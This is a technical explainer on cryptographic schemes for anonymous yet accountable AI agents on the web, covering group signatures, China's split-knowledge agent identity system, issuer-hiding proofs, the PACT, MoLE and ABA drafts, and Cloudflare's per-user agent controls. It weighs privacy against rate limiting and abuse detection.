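The issuer and the opener don't have to be the same organisation. In Boneh and colleagues' scheme, the issuing and opening keys are unrelated, so an industry body could admit vendors while an independent body held the opening key. Takada and colleagues compare designs for anonymous networks that give the opening power to different parties, including the sender's internet provider, an auditor, a judge and the police. An internet provider is a poor choice because it already knows who the sender is and carries the traffic, so it could unmask users or frame them by itself.

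A group signature proves that a member sent a particular request, but not that the request was abusive. Lacan therefore has each site publish a *contract* in advance, a rule that anyone can apply to a message to get a yes or no answer. The site can ask for the sender's identity only if the message breaks the rule that was in force when the session began. Takada and colleagues give a public list of forbidden words as an example, and they exclude rules that are ambiguous or depend on a secret.

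Some of the rules that sites set for agents would work this way. One example is "no requests for pages under /private", where a site couldn't invent a violation because it can't forge the agent's signature. Many kinds of abuse would be harder to handle, because trying a stolen password looks the same as mistyping one, and each request in a flood may be harmless on its own. Someone would have to judge those cases, and the opener would then need the site's traffic records as well as the signatures.

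Cryptography can also restrict what the opener can open. Ohara, Sakai and colleagues (2017) improved a type of group signature that has "message-dependent opening", which exposes only the signers of messages identified as problematic. The opener needs an additional key for each such message, and a second authority can control the making of those keys. If an agent signed a short description of its action, such as "login attempt", the second authority could let the opener identify the signers of login attempts but not of visits to product pages.

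Several parties can also share the opening key. In the example above, the opener's key was *s* = 3 and *t* = 5. One holder could keep the shares 8 and 2, and another 6 and 3. These add up to 14 and 5, which is equivalent to 3 and 5 because exponents in this group wrap around at 11. To open 12, 2 and 6, the first holder computes 12⁸ × 2² = 9 and the second computes 12⁶ × 2³ = 3. Multiplying their answers gives 27, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 23, the same number a single opener would find. Neither holder sees the other's share. A more general method lets any three of five holders open a signature, while any two learn nothing.

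Splitting the opening key among several holders makes secret misuse harder, since a corrupt holder needs accomplices. It also slows legitimate opening, and if too many holders lose their shares, nobody can open any signatures.

### Splitting the knowledge between two agencies in China

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, July 2026) describes a national identity system for agents in China. The system has the same aim as a group signature but splits the knowledge between government bodies instead of encrypting it. The authors call this split-knowledge binding. The paper is an insiders' account, because its authors work for organisations that built or run the system and the first author's company holds shares in the joint venture that operates it.

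| Body | What it holds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | A person's legal identity and a reference number | Which agents the person runs |
| State Information Center | The reference number and the keys and addresses of the person's agents | Who the person is |
| China Internet Network Information Center | The agents' public addresses | Any link to a person |

A person proves their identity to the ministry once, with a face scan. The ministry gives the State Information Center a reference number that it uses for that person only with the Center. The person then registers each agent's public key with the Center, which issues a credential stating that a verified person or organisation stands behind the agent. Sites can ask for proof of this at each call, and they keep the proofs as evidence. (Companies prove their identity to a different agency.)

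To trace an agent, a legal authority orders the Center to hand over the reference number, then orders the ministry to say whose it is. Only that authority ever holds both answers. This isn't a threshold scheme, and no technical control would block an improper order. Only policy and law restrain the two agencies. Each agency can log its own step, but no overseer can currently combine the logs to check a whole trace. The authorities don't notify the person they identify.

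The design protects people's names from sites much better than it protects agents from targeted content. Every agent has a public address that stays the same on every site. A site can therefore recognise an agent at each visit, and sites that share records can build a profile of it. The person behind the agent remains unnamed unless the agent's behaviour reveals who they are, but a site could learn the agent's habits over several visits and alter the page for that agent alone.

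He and colleagues planned a public launch for the third quarter of 2026 and reported no measurements from actual use. No launch announcement seems to have followed. Other Chinese identity schemes have gone ahead. In July, Yicai's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026) reported new national standards for connecting agents and the first 2,000 or so traceable identity codes. Xiamen Daily's *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026) reported that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology began a trial of a separate identity network in Xiamen in September, its second city after Beijing.

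### Compelling or corrupting the opener

An authority that can identify abusers can also identify everyone else in the group. A government can order it to do so, an employee can sell identities, and an intruder can steal the key. Security researchers raised similar objections in 1997 and 2015 reports on giving governments access to encrypted messages. As He and colleagues summarise them, such access creates a valuable target, adds dangerous complexity and sets a precedent. They argue that splitting the knowledge between two agencies addresses the first objection, because a thief who breaks into one agency gets a useless half. They claim to address complexity only in part, and do not claim to address precedent.

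The main argument for group signatures is that if nobody can ever trace an agent, its owner has immunity. This is persuasive when someone has lost money to a fraudulent agent and needs someone to sue. It is weaker for scraping and request floods, where a site mostly needs the behaviour to stop and can block an agent without knowing who owns it.

He and colleagues concede that a threshold scheme would resist abuse better than their own, but object that it would be hard to run on a national scale and that the state would probably appoint all the keyholders anyway. They also suggest that ordering two agencies to act leaves a paper trail, which a purely cryptographic split may not. That advantage is fairly weak when no one can combine the two halves of the trail. They argue that a state should not deploy such a system unless courts credibly restrain the tracing authority, and they decline to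 judge whether China meets that condition.

An international group of vendors would have more freedom to choose keyholders than a national system does. It could give shares to organisations in five countries and require any three to agree, so no single government could force an opening. This would matter most for the bots that Rescorla and Barnes worry about, such as one that tracks law enforcement on government sites. A group signature would hide that bot from the site, but if there were only one opener, the same government might be able to compel it.

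Even well-chosen keyholders can't protect old signatures indefinitely. Every group signature contains the signer's identity, so anyone who has recorded one can wait for the law to change or the key to leak. A quantum computer could also calculate *s* and *t* from the public key and open every signature made with Boneh and colleagues' scheme. The Privacy Pass group abandoned ARC over a milder version of this problem, in which a quantum computer could only have linked an agent's visits to one another. Some group signatures are designed to withstand quantum computers, but they are much larger.

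## Hiding which organisation vouched for the agent

Tokens, credit balances and group signatures can hide which of an issuer's clients is visiting, but the site still knows the issuer, so a vendor that issues credentials to its own agents reveals itself. Vendors can avoid this either by sharing an independent issuer or by using issuer hiding, which lets each vendor keep its own key. With issuer hiding, the agent proves that its credential is valid under one of the keys the site accepts, without showing which one. PACT and MoLE, the two designs in which Anchors vouch for visitors, both rely on issuer hiding.

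### Why vendors might not share an issuer

Privacy Pass encourages issuers to work with many attesters, so that sites can't discriminate between visitors based on who vetted them. In the MoLE architecture, Schlesinger and colleagues argue that such arrangements are hard to organise and tend to break up. Whenever an issuer adds or drops an attester, it has to coordinate the change with every site that relies on its key. Those sites may also have different standards, as when a ticket seller requires a paid account but a news site accepts a solved puzzle. An issuer that serves both will probably end up with two keys, which leaves each visitor hidden among fewer others. Careful vendors also have little reason to share a key with careless ones.

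In MoLE, each Anchor signs with its own key, and each Moderator chooses which Anchors to accept. A shop could accept OpenAI, a bank and an email provider without the three having to agree on anything. If it later stopped trusting the email provider, it could remove that provider's key and keep accepting the other two.

### Proving that one of several keys signed

Suppose the shop accepts two Anchors, whose public keys are 3 and 13, and the agent has a signature from the Anchor with key 13. If the agent showed this signature unchanged, the shop would have to check it against 13 and would learn which Anchor signed it. So the agent disguises the key by raising it to a random power, say 4, and taking the remainder after division by 23. For 13⁴ the remainder is 18, and the shop sees only the 18. But 3⁹ leaves the same remainder, so either key could have produced the disguised one, and even a quantum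 computer couldn't work out which did.

The agent must then make the signature match the disguised key. Key-randomisable signature schemes let it do this without the Anchor's private key. In a simple scheme, the signature on a message *m* is H(*m*)^*x*, where *x* is the private key. Raising the signature to the power 4 gives H(*m*)^(4*x*), and 4*x* is the private key for the disguised key, 18. *Achieving Flexible and Secure Authentication with Strong Privacy in Decentralized Networks* (2025) finds this way of disguising a key in several earlier schemes.

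Anyone could invent a key and sign with it, so the agent also has to prove that it got 18 by raising an accepted key to a power it knows. To prove this for the key 13 alone, the agent would pick a random number *a* and send T = 13^*a*. The shop would reply with a random challenge *c*, the agent would answer with *z* = *a* + 4*c*, and the shop would check that 13^*z* = T · 18^*c*. An agent that didn't know the power 4 couldn't answer an unexpected challenge, but if it knew the challenge in advance, it could pick any *z* and work backwards to a T that fits.

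An OR proof makes use of that loophole. The agent gives an honest proof for one key and a fake proof for the other:

1. For key 3, the agent chooses a challenge of 5 and an answer of 2 in advance. It works backwards to T = 3² / 18⁵ = 3.
2. For key 13, it picks *a* = 3 and computes T = 13³ = 12.
3. It sends both values of T and receives a total, say 9, which the two challenges must add up to. It has already used 5, so the challenge for key 13 must be 4. The answer is 3 + 4 × 4 = 19, which becomes 8 because exponents in this group wrap around at 11.
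4. The shop checks that 5 + 4 = 9, that 3² = 3 × 18⁵ (both sides are 9) and that 13⁸ = 12 × 18⁴ (both sides are 2).

All the checks pass, and the shop can't tell which proof the agent worked out backwards. The agent couldn't have faked both, because it learned the total only after fixing both values of T. In practice, the agent computes the total itself with a hash, as in a group signature. If the shop accepts *n* Anchors, the agent fakes *n* − 1 proofs and produces one honestly.

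### What the proof costs

The MoLE drafts give their scheme of this kind the placeholder name IHAT, for Issuer-Hiding Anonymous Token. In the protocols draft by Schlesinger and colleagues, the Anchor blindly signs a nullifier that the client chose. The client later reveals the nullifier and gives an OR proof that the signature is valid under one of the accepted keys. The proof also covers a hash of the Moderator's challenge, so a copied proof cannot answer a different challenge. IHAT runs on an ordinary elliptic curve and needs no pairings.

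The document that is meant to define IHAT's mathematics was unfinished in July. *Issuer-Hiding Anonymous Tokens and Credentials from Key-Randomizable Signatures* (Flamini, Friedrichs and colleagues, 2026) may show what it will contain. The paper builds issuer-hiding tokens from an existing blind signature scheme and mentions MoLE as a use for them. Jonathan Katz, who co-wrote the paper, also co-designed ACT.

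An OR proof grows with the number of Anchors. On IHAT's curve, a plain OR proof needs a 32-byte challenge and a 32-byte answer for each Anchor, so 20 Anchors would take about 1.3 kB and 1,000 would take 64 kB. *MoLE HTTP Transport* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) puts the proof in an HTTP header and acknowledges that large headers are hard to deploy. Common web servers reject headers longer than about 8 kB by default. Once the client had encoded it as text, a plain OR proof would reach that limit at fewer than 100 Anchors.

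The drafts' other option, Longfellow, is a general proof system developed at Google that works with documents people may already have on their phones, such as digital driving licences. The algebra above can't disguise the ordinary signatures on these documents. Longfellow instead turns the whole signature check into a circuit, a long list of additions and multiplications, and proves that the client knows inputs that satisfy it. Hiding the issuer requires only a slightly larger circuit. Frigo (2025), a Google engineer, described an experiment in which letting the circuit accept any of 1,000 keys added negligible proving time and proof size.

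However, the technical summary *Longfellow* gives the basic proof's size as about 300 kB, which is too large for a header. It reports that a phone takes 1.2 seconds to prove a full identity document and that checking the proof takes 0.7 seconds. *An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World* (2025) gives similar figures. If a Moderator admitted 100,000 newcomers a day, their Longfellow proofs would total 30 GB, compared with about 130 MB for OR proofs over 20 Anchors. But clients need this proof only when they exchange an endorsement for a credential, so even Longfellow may be practical.

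Longfellow's other weakness is that the Anchor doesn't have to take part. This makes adoption easier, but then nobody limits how many endorsements a client can obtain. Schlesinger and colleagues therefore prefer Anchors that participate.

BBS credentials can keep proofs small however many issuers a site accepts. In an early version of the idea, the site signs each accepted issuer's key, and the client proves in zero knowledge that its credential is valid under one of the signed keys. *Compact Issuer-Hiding Authentication, Application to Anonymous Credential* (Sanders and Traoré, 2024) made such proofs compact for another type of signature, and *Issuer Hiding for BBS-Based Anonymous Credentials* (Katz and Sefranek, 2025) did so for BBS. In both schemes, the site needs its own secret key to check a proof. *Constant-Size Issuer Hiding for BBS Credentials via Randomizable Keys* (Flamini, Friedrichs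 and Lehmann, 2026) removed that requirement with a scheme called IHBBS.

| Method | Effect of adding Anchors | Secret key needed to check the proof? | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain OR proof, as in IHAT | Grows in proportion | No | About 64 bytes per Anchor (estimate) |
| Longfellow | Negligible up to 1,000 | No | About 300 kB |
| Sanders and Traoré; Katz and Sefranek | None | Yes | Constant |
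| IHBBS | None | No | Constant |

An OR proof is small and simple enough for a shop that accepts a few dozen Anchors. The constant-size schemes matter more for a shop that accepts hundreds or thousands, which would also let each agent hide among a larger group. More complex OR proofs can also grow more slowly, so that doubling the number of Anchors adds only a fixed amount to the proof's size.

### How PACT and MoLE work

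On 22 June 2026, Cloudflare announced PACT together with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. Engineers from several of these companies had begun sketching the design at a workshop in May. On 6 July, Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, who work for Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare, published the MoLE drafts, which describe the same roles and exchanges in more detail.

Mozilla notes that a request limit is useless if an attacker can easily get a new identity whenever the old one reaches its limit. The limit therefore has to be tied to something scarce. Apple uses hardware, but Mozilla argues that a phone number, a paid subscription or an account in good standing would also work. For example, a VPN company could vouch for each of its subscribers, so that a site could limit them individually instead of blocking the address they share.

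If the washing-machine shop acts as its own Moderator, the process runs as follows.

1. **Endorsement.** The agent or its user already has a relationship with an Anchor, such as a paid account. The Anchor blindly signs the client's nullifier, and the result is called an Endorsement. It is valid for one fixed period, or epoch, and the Anchor limits how many each account receives.
2. **Redemption.** The agent requests a page, and the shop replies with status code 401 and the list of Anchor keys it accepts. The agent sends its nullifier, the proof that one of those Anchors signed it, and a request for a credential. The shop checks the proof and the epoch, makes sure that it hasn't seen the nullifier before, and issues a credential with a starting allowance.
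3. **Presentation.** The agent requests the page again and shows the credential. The shop tests it with a yes-or-no question, such as whether the balance is at least 10, and learns only the answer.
4. **Update.** Along with the page, the shop returns a replacement credential with a higher or lower balance. To cut the agent off, it returns none.

The shop can also make credentials optional. It then serves the page as usual and adds a note that a visitor with a credential could get a higher limit.

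MoLE separates the Endorsement from the credential because different parties need to check them. Unrelated sites must be able to check an Endorsement, so anyone can do so with the Anchor's public key. Only the Moderator has to check and change the credential, so the credential can use ACT, which requires the issuer's private key. A shop can therefore issue its own ACT credentials without learning the vendor at first contact, because it accepts an Endorsement without learning which Anchor issued it.

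| Party | What it learns | What it doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor | Which account received an Endorsement, and when | Where the agent redeems it |
| Moderator, at redemption | That an accepted Anchor vouched for the visitor in the current epoch | Which Anchor it was, and who the visitor is |
| Moderator, at each visit | Whether the credential passes the test | The balance, the Anchor and any earlier visits |

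Schlesinger and colleagues intend this to hold even if Anchors and Moderators share their records and later obtain a quantum computer. The site still sees the page requested and the visitor's network address. Mozilla adds that each site should have only one Moderator. If a site could test visitors for credentials from many Moderators, the combination each visitor held could identify them.

As with Privacy Pass tokens, timing can still connect the records. In the protocols draft's example, the client asks the Anchor for an Endorsement only after the Moderator has challenged it. The architecture draft discourages this, and real clients would need to collect Endorsements in advance.

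Nobody seems to have deployed either design by early December 2026. Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* (2026) reported on 31 July that the companies had released nothing, not even a browser trial, and The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* noted that they had given no timetable. The IETF has opened a mailing list for MoLE, but the list doesn't belong to a working group. The architecture draft was still in its first version in late August, and all three drafts expire on 7 January 2027 unless someone revises them. The drafts leave basic questions open, including how Anchors replace their keys and how ACT's payments translate into yes-or-no tests. The cryptography is moving faster than the standard, with Flamini, Friedrichs and colleagues revising their paper on issuer-hiding tokens on 5 October.

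### Whose credential the agent carries

An agent can use MoLE with its user's credential or with one that rests on an Endorsement from its own operator.

An agent that uses its user's credential is hidden among everyone who holds a credential from that Moderator under the same policy, most of whom may be people. But the user is then responsible for what the agent does. Mozilla also points out that a site needn't give the agent more access than it would give the user, so an agent that opens 50 pages in a minute may hit a limit meant for a person.

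Sharing one credential between a user and their agent is also awkward. A client must not offer the same credential in two places at once, because a site could delay one visit, see which other visitor became unable to answer, and conclude that both visits came from the same client. A person browsing the shop while their agent opens pages there would therefore need a second credential, and so a second Endorsement. If the agent runs on the vendor's servers, the user's browser would also have to hand over the credential or produce proofs on the agent's behalf, and the drafts don't explain how.

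The alternative is for the agent's operator to run its own Anchor. OpenAI could endorse its agents in the same way that a bank endorses its customers, and the agents' conduct would then have no effect on their users' own credentials. Here the size of the crowd depends on what else the shop accepts:

- If the shop accepts OpenAI's Anchor in the same set as banks, email providers and other vendors, OpenAI's agents are hidden among all their clients.
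- If the shop keeps a separate set of Anchors for agents, it knows that the visitor is an agent, and OpenAI's agents are hidden only among those of the other vendors in the set.
- If that separate set contains only OpenAI's Anchor, the shop knows the vendor, and issuer hiding achieves nothing.

Many sites would probably want a separate set for agents' Anchors, because in a mixed set they couldn't give agents a different limit, price or page. Mozilla says that sites can decide how to treat agents by choosing which Anchors to accept. But in a mixed set, a site can only choose whether to accept an agents' Anchor. Once it does, it can't tell which visitors are agents.

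Separating agents from people would remove the protection against targeted content that agents get from being in the same anonymity set. Even a mixed set would protect a large vendor less as automated traffic grows. The Next Web cites Cloudflare data from June 2026 in which automated systems made about 58% of requests for web content. If all those systems carried credentials from the mixed set, and one vendor ran 60% of them, that vendor would account for about 35% of the set. Many of these systems are crawlers that may never carry such credentials, so the 35% figure is closer to a worst case than a forecast.

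Search Engine Journal argues that PACT can't help with agents that act on their own, because it proves only that a person is present. That fits Cloudflare's announcement, which describes tokens from sites with "strong knowledge of 'personhood'", but Schlesinger and colleagues write in the MoLE architecture that the same design can serve autonomous crawlers. Search Engine Journal does identify a real gap, though, because a MoLE credential shows that the agent is in good standing but not what its user has authorised it to do, such as spend 500 euros on a washing machine.

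### Everyone starts with the weakest Anchor's allowance

Hiding the Anchor prevents a shop from giving more access to newcomers with stronger endorsements. If it gave a bank's customers 1,000 requests and a free email provider's users 10, each newcomer's allowance would reveal their Anchor. Mozilla therefore concludes that every newcomer has to start with the same access, and that in practice the weakest accepted Anchor determines how much.

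Schlesinger and colleagues calculate that a malicious user with E Endorsements, who can make X requests on each credential before a Moderator revokes it, can make X × E requests in total. An attacker who has collected 500 Endorsements through free email accounts can therefore make 50,000 requests at a shop that allows each newcomer 100. To reduce this to 5,000, the shop has to cut the starting allowance to 10 for everyone, including the bank's customers. An agent that needs to open 50 product pages will then run out of requests after 10, unless the shop raises its balance along the way.

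The shop can raise the balance of a visitor who behaves well. This helps a person who returns to the same newspaper every day more than an agent that compares 20 shops and may never visit most of them again. A Moderator that serves many sites would help the agent, because good behaviour at one site would earn access to the others. But this favours the largest Moderators, whose growth Schlesinger and colleagues list among the remaining risks of centralisation.

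A shop could instead divide its Anchors into a strong set and a weak set, with a different starting allowance for each. If it had 16 Anchors of equal size and put eight in each set, it would learn one bit about every newcomer, and each Anchor would be hidden among eight instead of 16. That may be a reasonable compromise, although every further division makes the sets smaller. The shop could also drop its weak Anchors. Mozilla worries that cautious sites will do this and leave a few established Anchors as gatekeepers.

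Schlesinger and colleagues write that letting sites rather than issuers choose Anchors resolves the tension in Privacy Pass. With this change, vendors don't need to negotiate with one another. But a careful vendor in a site's mixed set still gets the same starting allowance as a careless one, much as it would if they shared an issuer, and the site now decides which vendors are grouped together. A careful vendor may prefer to sign with its own name and be judged on its own record.

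*Improved Issuer Hiding for BBS-based Anonymous Credentials* (Kaaniche, Kane and colleagues, 2026) shows that earlier security models for issuer hiding assume honest issuers. It describes attacks in which a user works with one corrupt issuer to forge credentials that appear to come from any issuer the site trusts, and nobody can find out which issuer helped. If a site accepts 20 Anchors, one corrupt Anchor would be enough to let in any number of abusive agents. Mozilla suggests giving each Anchor an abuse score, computed from encrypted reports, so that a site could find which Anchor the abuse came from without learning which Anchor vouched for any one visitor.

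Kaaniche and colleagues propose a more direct remedy, in which every proof also contains the issuer's public key, encrypted so that only a designated authority can read it. The authority resembles the opener of a group signature, except that it identifies the organisation that vouched for the agent, not the agent itself. But if an agent's operator runs its own Anchor, identifying the organisation comes close to identifying the agent, and whoever controls the authority could learn the vendor behind any recorded visit.

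## Holding an unnamed agent to account

Sites want agents to be accountable, but that can mean at least five different things, and only some of them require a name. The washing-machine shop might want to:

- limit how much any one agent takes from it
- admit only agents that meet some condition, such as belonging to a registered company
- cut off an agent that misbehaves
- audit an agent's conduct over weeks or months
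- help a court or regulator find out who was responsible for something

| Demand | Web Bot Auth signature | Single-use token | ARC or ACT | Group signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit volume | For the vendor as a whole | Across all sites together | At each site | No |
| Set entry conditions | If the site looks up the vendor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cut off after abuse | Yes, along with the vendor's other customers | No | With ACT, until the agent gets a new credential | Yes, if an authority expels the member |
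| Audit over time | The vendor's traffic | No | No | Only the opener could |
| Name to a court | The vendor | No | No | Through the opener |

MoLE belongs with ACT here because a MoLE site can issue ACT credentials. Hiding the Anchor makes the entry condition less specific, since the site learns that the visitor met one of several policies but not which one.

Auditing conflicts with anonymity more deeply than the other demands do. To audit an agent, a site has to know which visits were that agent's, and unlinkability prevents that. Better cryptography won't remove this conflict. A court's demand is easier to meet, because an opener can withhold the name from the site and release it to the court later.

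### Anonymous Bot Authentication

Anonymous Bot Authentication (ABA) aims to meet only the demands that don't need a name. Rescorla and Barnes published it in April 2026 and revised it on 19 July. They warn that it hasn't yet had significant security analysis. In the July version, an agent gets access to the shop as follows.

1. The agent's operator registers with an Anchor and shows that it meets the Anchor's policy, for example by proving that it is a registered company or by paying $100. The Anchor signs an ordinary digital statement to that effect, which serves as the Endorsement.
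2. At a shop where it has no credential yet, the agent gives a Longfellow proof that it holds such a statement. The proof comes with a nullifier for that shop's domain and the current time window. The shop learns that the Anchor vetted the visitor, and that nobody has used this Endorsement there in this window.
3. The shop issues an ACT credential with a usage limit.
4. The agent spends from that credential on each request. If it runs out, the nullifier keeps it from starting again in the same window.

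The shop chooses the limit and can set a higher one for an Anchor that vets heavy crawlers. The shop has to treat all of one Anchor's clients alike, since it can't tell them apart. If the agent also hides its Anchor, the limit must be the same for every Anchor in the set.

The proof in step 2 is large and slow to check, so the agent gives it only once. At the sizes and speeds quoted earlier for Longfellow and ACT, giving a new proof for each of 100 pages would take about 30 MB and 70 seconds of checking. Giving one proof and then spending ACT credits for each page would take about half a megabyte and less than a second.

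The example policies suit a company with one crawler better than a vendor with a million customers. If OpenAI registered once, all its customers would share one allowance at each shop and might use up a limit of 1,000 requests in a few minutes. OpenAI would need many Endorsements, perhaps one for each customer, and the Anchor would have to decide how many were reasonable.

### What changed between April and July

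In the April version, Rescorla and Barnes had the attester sign the statement and the site issue an ARC credential in return for the proof. In July they moved the design to MoLE and ACT, three days before the Privacy Pass group stopped work on ARC.

With ACT, a site can withhold the refund from an agent that misbehaves, which shuts the agent out until the next window. ARC alone gives the site no way to cut the agent off.

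The April draft also explains why the designers passed over other credentials for the first step. With single-use tokens, an agent would have to return to the attester for every site it visits. BBS credentials need pairings and have no obvious route to a quantum-resistant version. Rescorla and Barnes note that MoLE's own IHAT endorsements take less computation than Longfellow and let the Anchor control its clients' request rates more tightly. But these endorsements have the same drawback as single-use tokens, so a crawler that visits 100,000 sites would need 100,000 of them.

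MoLE's nullifier for Longfellow doesn't seem to include the Moderator's identity, so an agent that used one Endorsement at two shops would show both the same nullifier. The shops could then link the visits by comparing records. Until the designers fix this, an agent would need a separate Endorsement for each shop, which would remove Longfellow's main advantage here.

### What ABA leaves out

Rescorla and Barnes provide their own list of what the design can and can't do for a site.

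| Use | Does ABA support it? |
|---|---|
| Limit the requests of a single bot | Yes |
| Admit bots that meet a condition or take part in a scheme, such as payment | Yes |
| Tell bots from people, or give them separate content | Yes, depending on how Anchors work |
| Authenticate a bot that changes or shares its network address | Yes |
| Keep a list of allowed or banned bots | No |
| Audit a bot's behaviour | No |
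| Authenticate services that work for the site itself | No |

Rescorla and Barnes leave some room for lists of approved vendors. A newspaper that wanted to admit only the three vendors that had bought a licence could accept an Anchor that vouches only for licence holders. Each vendor would then be hidden among only three. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that such finer controls make privacy worse.

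Sites also can't build a reputation for each bot from what they observe. The draft makes the Anchor responsible for assessing bots and passing the result to sites. But the Anchor doesn't see which sites its clients visit, and a site that suffers abuse can't identify the client that caused it. The Anchor can therefore judge a client only by what the client shows at registration or by complaints that arrive some other way.

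### The case for a name

If a named vendor's agents damage one shop, every other shop can hear about it and respond, whereas an ACT penalty applies at only one site and for one time window. A vendor that can't escape its record also has a stronger reason to police its own customers.

Naming the vendor also lets a site make agreements with it. A shop might let a vendor's agents open ten times the usual number of pages in exchange for a share of the sales. The shop has to recognise those agents to honour the agreement, and it has to know which vendor to sue if the vendor breaks it.

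A site needs someone to contact when a bot malfunctions. Cloudflare's *Building a better Internet with responsible AI bot principles* asks companies to disclose the legal entity responsible for each bot and a point of contact. If a faulty update makes a vendor's agents submit the same order form repeatedly, one phone call can get the vendor to withdraw the update, which also protects shops that haven't noticed the problem. If the agents are anonymous, each shop has to find and block the fault separately, and the vendor may not find out for hours.

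The best argument for names, though, is that some abuse is visible only across many requests. Rescorla and Barnes concede that credential stuffing, in which an attacker tries stolen passwords in bulk, becomes harder to detect. Suppose 5% of honest logins fail because someone mistypes a password. An honest visitor would fail five times in a row about once in three million tries, so a shop that can link the attempts can be nearly certain of an attack. If it can't link them, the five failures look like the ordinary mistakes it sees all day.

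ACT recovers some of this, because the penalties for failed logins add up in the agent's hidden balance. But the balance reflects only behaviour the shop has already decided to penalise. With named records, an investigator can search six months of visits for a pattern that nobody had thought of, such as an agent that repeatedly puts the last washing machine in its basket and never buys it.

Others want names so that there is evidence in a dispute. *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses by Loosemore (2026) of the consultancy Public Digital, recommends that a service check the operator's signature on every consequential request and refuse any request without one. It also recommends that the service check what the person allowed the agent to do, keep a record, and give the person a receipt and a way to undo the action.

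But Loosemore's own briefing shows the limits of this. Some agents act inside a person's ordinary browser and won't sign anything, so a service may be unable to tell them from the customer. Here Loosemore relies on limits on the action itself, such as a spending cap or a fresh request for confirmation, which work whether a person or an agent is acting. *Intent, Not Identity*, by Reyzelman (2026), makes a related objection, that a site can know who is making a request and still not know whether to allow it. Flanagan adds that a site can often establish that an agent has authority for an action without identifying the person who granted it.

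The case for naming agents is much stronger when they buy things or log in than when they only read. A shop that sells a washing machine learns the customer's name and address anyway, and both sides benefit from a record of who agreed to what. A shop that only shows a price needs to know far less, and altered content does its harm while an agent is reading. An agent could compare 20 shops anonymously and sign its requests only at the one where it buys. If that shop raised the price after seeing the signature, the agent could notice by comparing the new price with the one it had just read.

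*Verifiable Identity Claims and Delegation Model (VICDM)*, an individual proposal to the IETF by Jovancevic (2026), also treats the two approaches as complementary. Under its rules, a visitor may stay anonymous or give a name, but must prove any name it gives. A site should trust a visitor with an unproven name less than an anonymous one.

### Acting on one user behind a shared agent

Cloudflare's November 2026 tools instead keep the vendor's name visible and also give the site a way to act on individual customers.

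Cloudflare starts from what it calls the Intermediation Principle. As Rijo reports, this means that users and sites should keep their business relationship, and everyone should keep their security responsibilities, even when an agent comes between them. If a person sends an agent to a site, the site should be able to hold that person responsible just as if they had visited it themselves. The agent and its operator must also be recognisable, "because an Agent can do what no User could". The principle covers agents on remote servers, such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots. Cloudflare announced a coalition called Trusted Agent Delegation to take the work to standards bodies, but did not name its members.

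Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (2026) introduced controls for sites that personal agents visit. According to AiSeek's *Cloudflare adds personal-agent analytics across security and account-abuse tools* (2026), a site can now see which personal agents visit it, how many requests each sends and which pages it requests. The site can allow each agent, block it, or block it only on pages with advertisements. Records of logins and new accounts show which agent was involved. If an attacker uses an agent on someone's account, the site can write a rule against that account's Hashed User ID without affecting the agent's other users.

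In *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection*, Lee explains that Cloudflare computes the Hashed User ID by hashing the username that a visitor enters at the site. The ID is therefore not a credential that the agent carries. Each domain gets its own version, so a username always produces the same ID at one shop, but that ID can't be used to recognise the customer at another. Cloudflare doesn't store the username itself as part of the service.

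The ID therefore exists only for visitors who log in. If someone has Muse copy the shop's whole catalogue without an account, there is no username to hash. The shop again has to choose between blocking Muse for everyone and putting up with the copying, the problem that led Cloudflare to propose anonymous credentials in 2025.

A shop that uses these tools knows which vendor's agent is visiting, which account it is using and which other agents have acted for that account. It could show an altered page only to one vendor's agents, or only to a single customer's. The hash keeps usernames out of Cloudflare's security records, but the shop already has its customers' usernames.

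The separate ID for each domain limits a danger that Flanagan describes, in which services pool what they know about a person's agents. An observer who sees visits to several airline websites learns that someone may be planning a trip. An observer who sees an agent's instructions might also learn that the traveller has a medical condition, a tight budget and a job interview that their employer doesn't know about. Flanagan worries that services could assemble such a picture from the information they exchange to trust an agent. AiSeek reports that Cloudflare next aims to pass on more of the user's context, which the company says will need privacy-aware methods. Cloudflare has not yet described those methods, and how much more a site will learn about the person depends on them.

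### How cheaters multiply credentials

Any penalty for an unnamed agent is only as strong as the limit on new credentials. Schlesinger and colleagues give the number of queries a cheater can make as X × E, where X is the number of queries from each credential and E is the number of Endorsements the cheater holds. A cheater who gets 50 queries from each credential and holds 10 Endorsements can make 500 queries.

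The site can reduce X, the average number of abusive requests a cheater gets from each credential, by detecting abuse sooner. If it recognises 2% of abusive requests and revokes the credential each time, X is 50. If it recognises 10%, X falls to 10, and the total across ten credentials falls from 500 to 100. E, the number of credentials a cheater can get, depends on how strictly the Anchors ration Endorsements.

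Each abusive request costs the price of an Endorsement divided by X. At the $100 registration fee that Rescorla and Barnes mention, if X is 50, each request costs $2. That would ruin a business that copies web pages, though perhaps not one that tests stolen bank passwords. If an Anchor instead endorses free email accounts that cost 10 cents each to create, each request costs a fifth of a cent.

The formula also covers only one site and one period. An ABA Endorsement works at every site, so the same 10 Endorsements allow 10,000 requests across 20 shops. Endorsements also renew each period. When a shop revokes a credential, unlinkability keeps the Anchor from learning which account it came from, so the Anchor endorses the same account again at the start of the next period. If the period is a day, the cheater gets 15,000 requests at a single shop in 30 days.

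A longer period would slow the cheater down, but an honest agent that lost its credential through a fault would also have to wait longer. Mistakes by an Anchor can be worse than these problems. Schlesinger and colleagues note that an Anchor that loses its records may endorse people too often, and that anyone who steals its key can make as many Endorsements as they like.

Rescorla and Barnes point out that two clients can also get round a limit without fake accounts if they visit different sites and collude. Suppose one crawler reads only booksellers and another reads only airlines, and each may make 1,000 requests a day at any site. If they share credentials, each can make 2,000 a day at the sites it reads, and no site can detect that the limit has been exceeded.

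### Lent and sold credentials

The two crawlers exploit a general weakness of anonymous credentials. A site can check that a credential is valid, but not that the visitor is the party the Anchor vetted.

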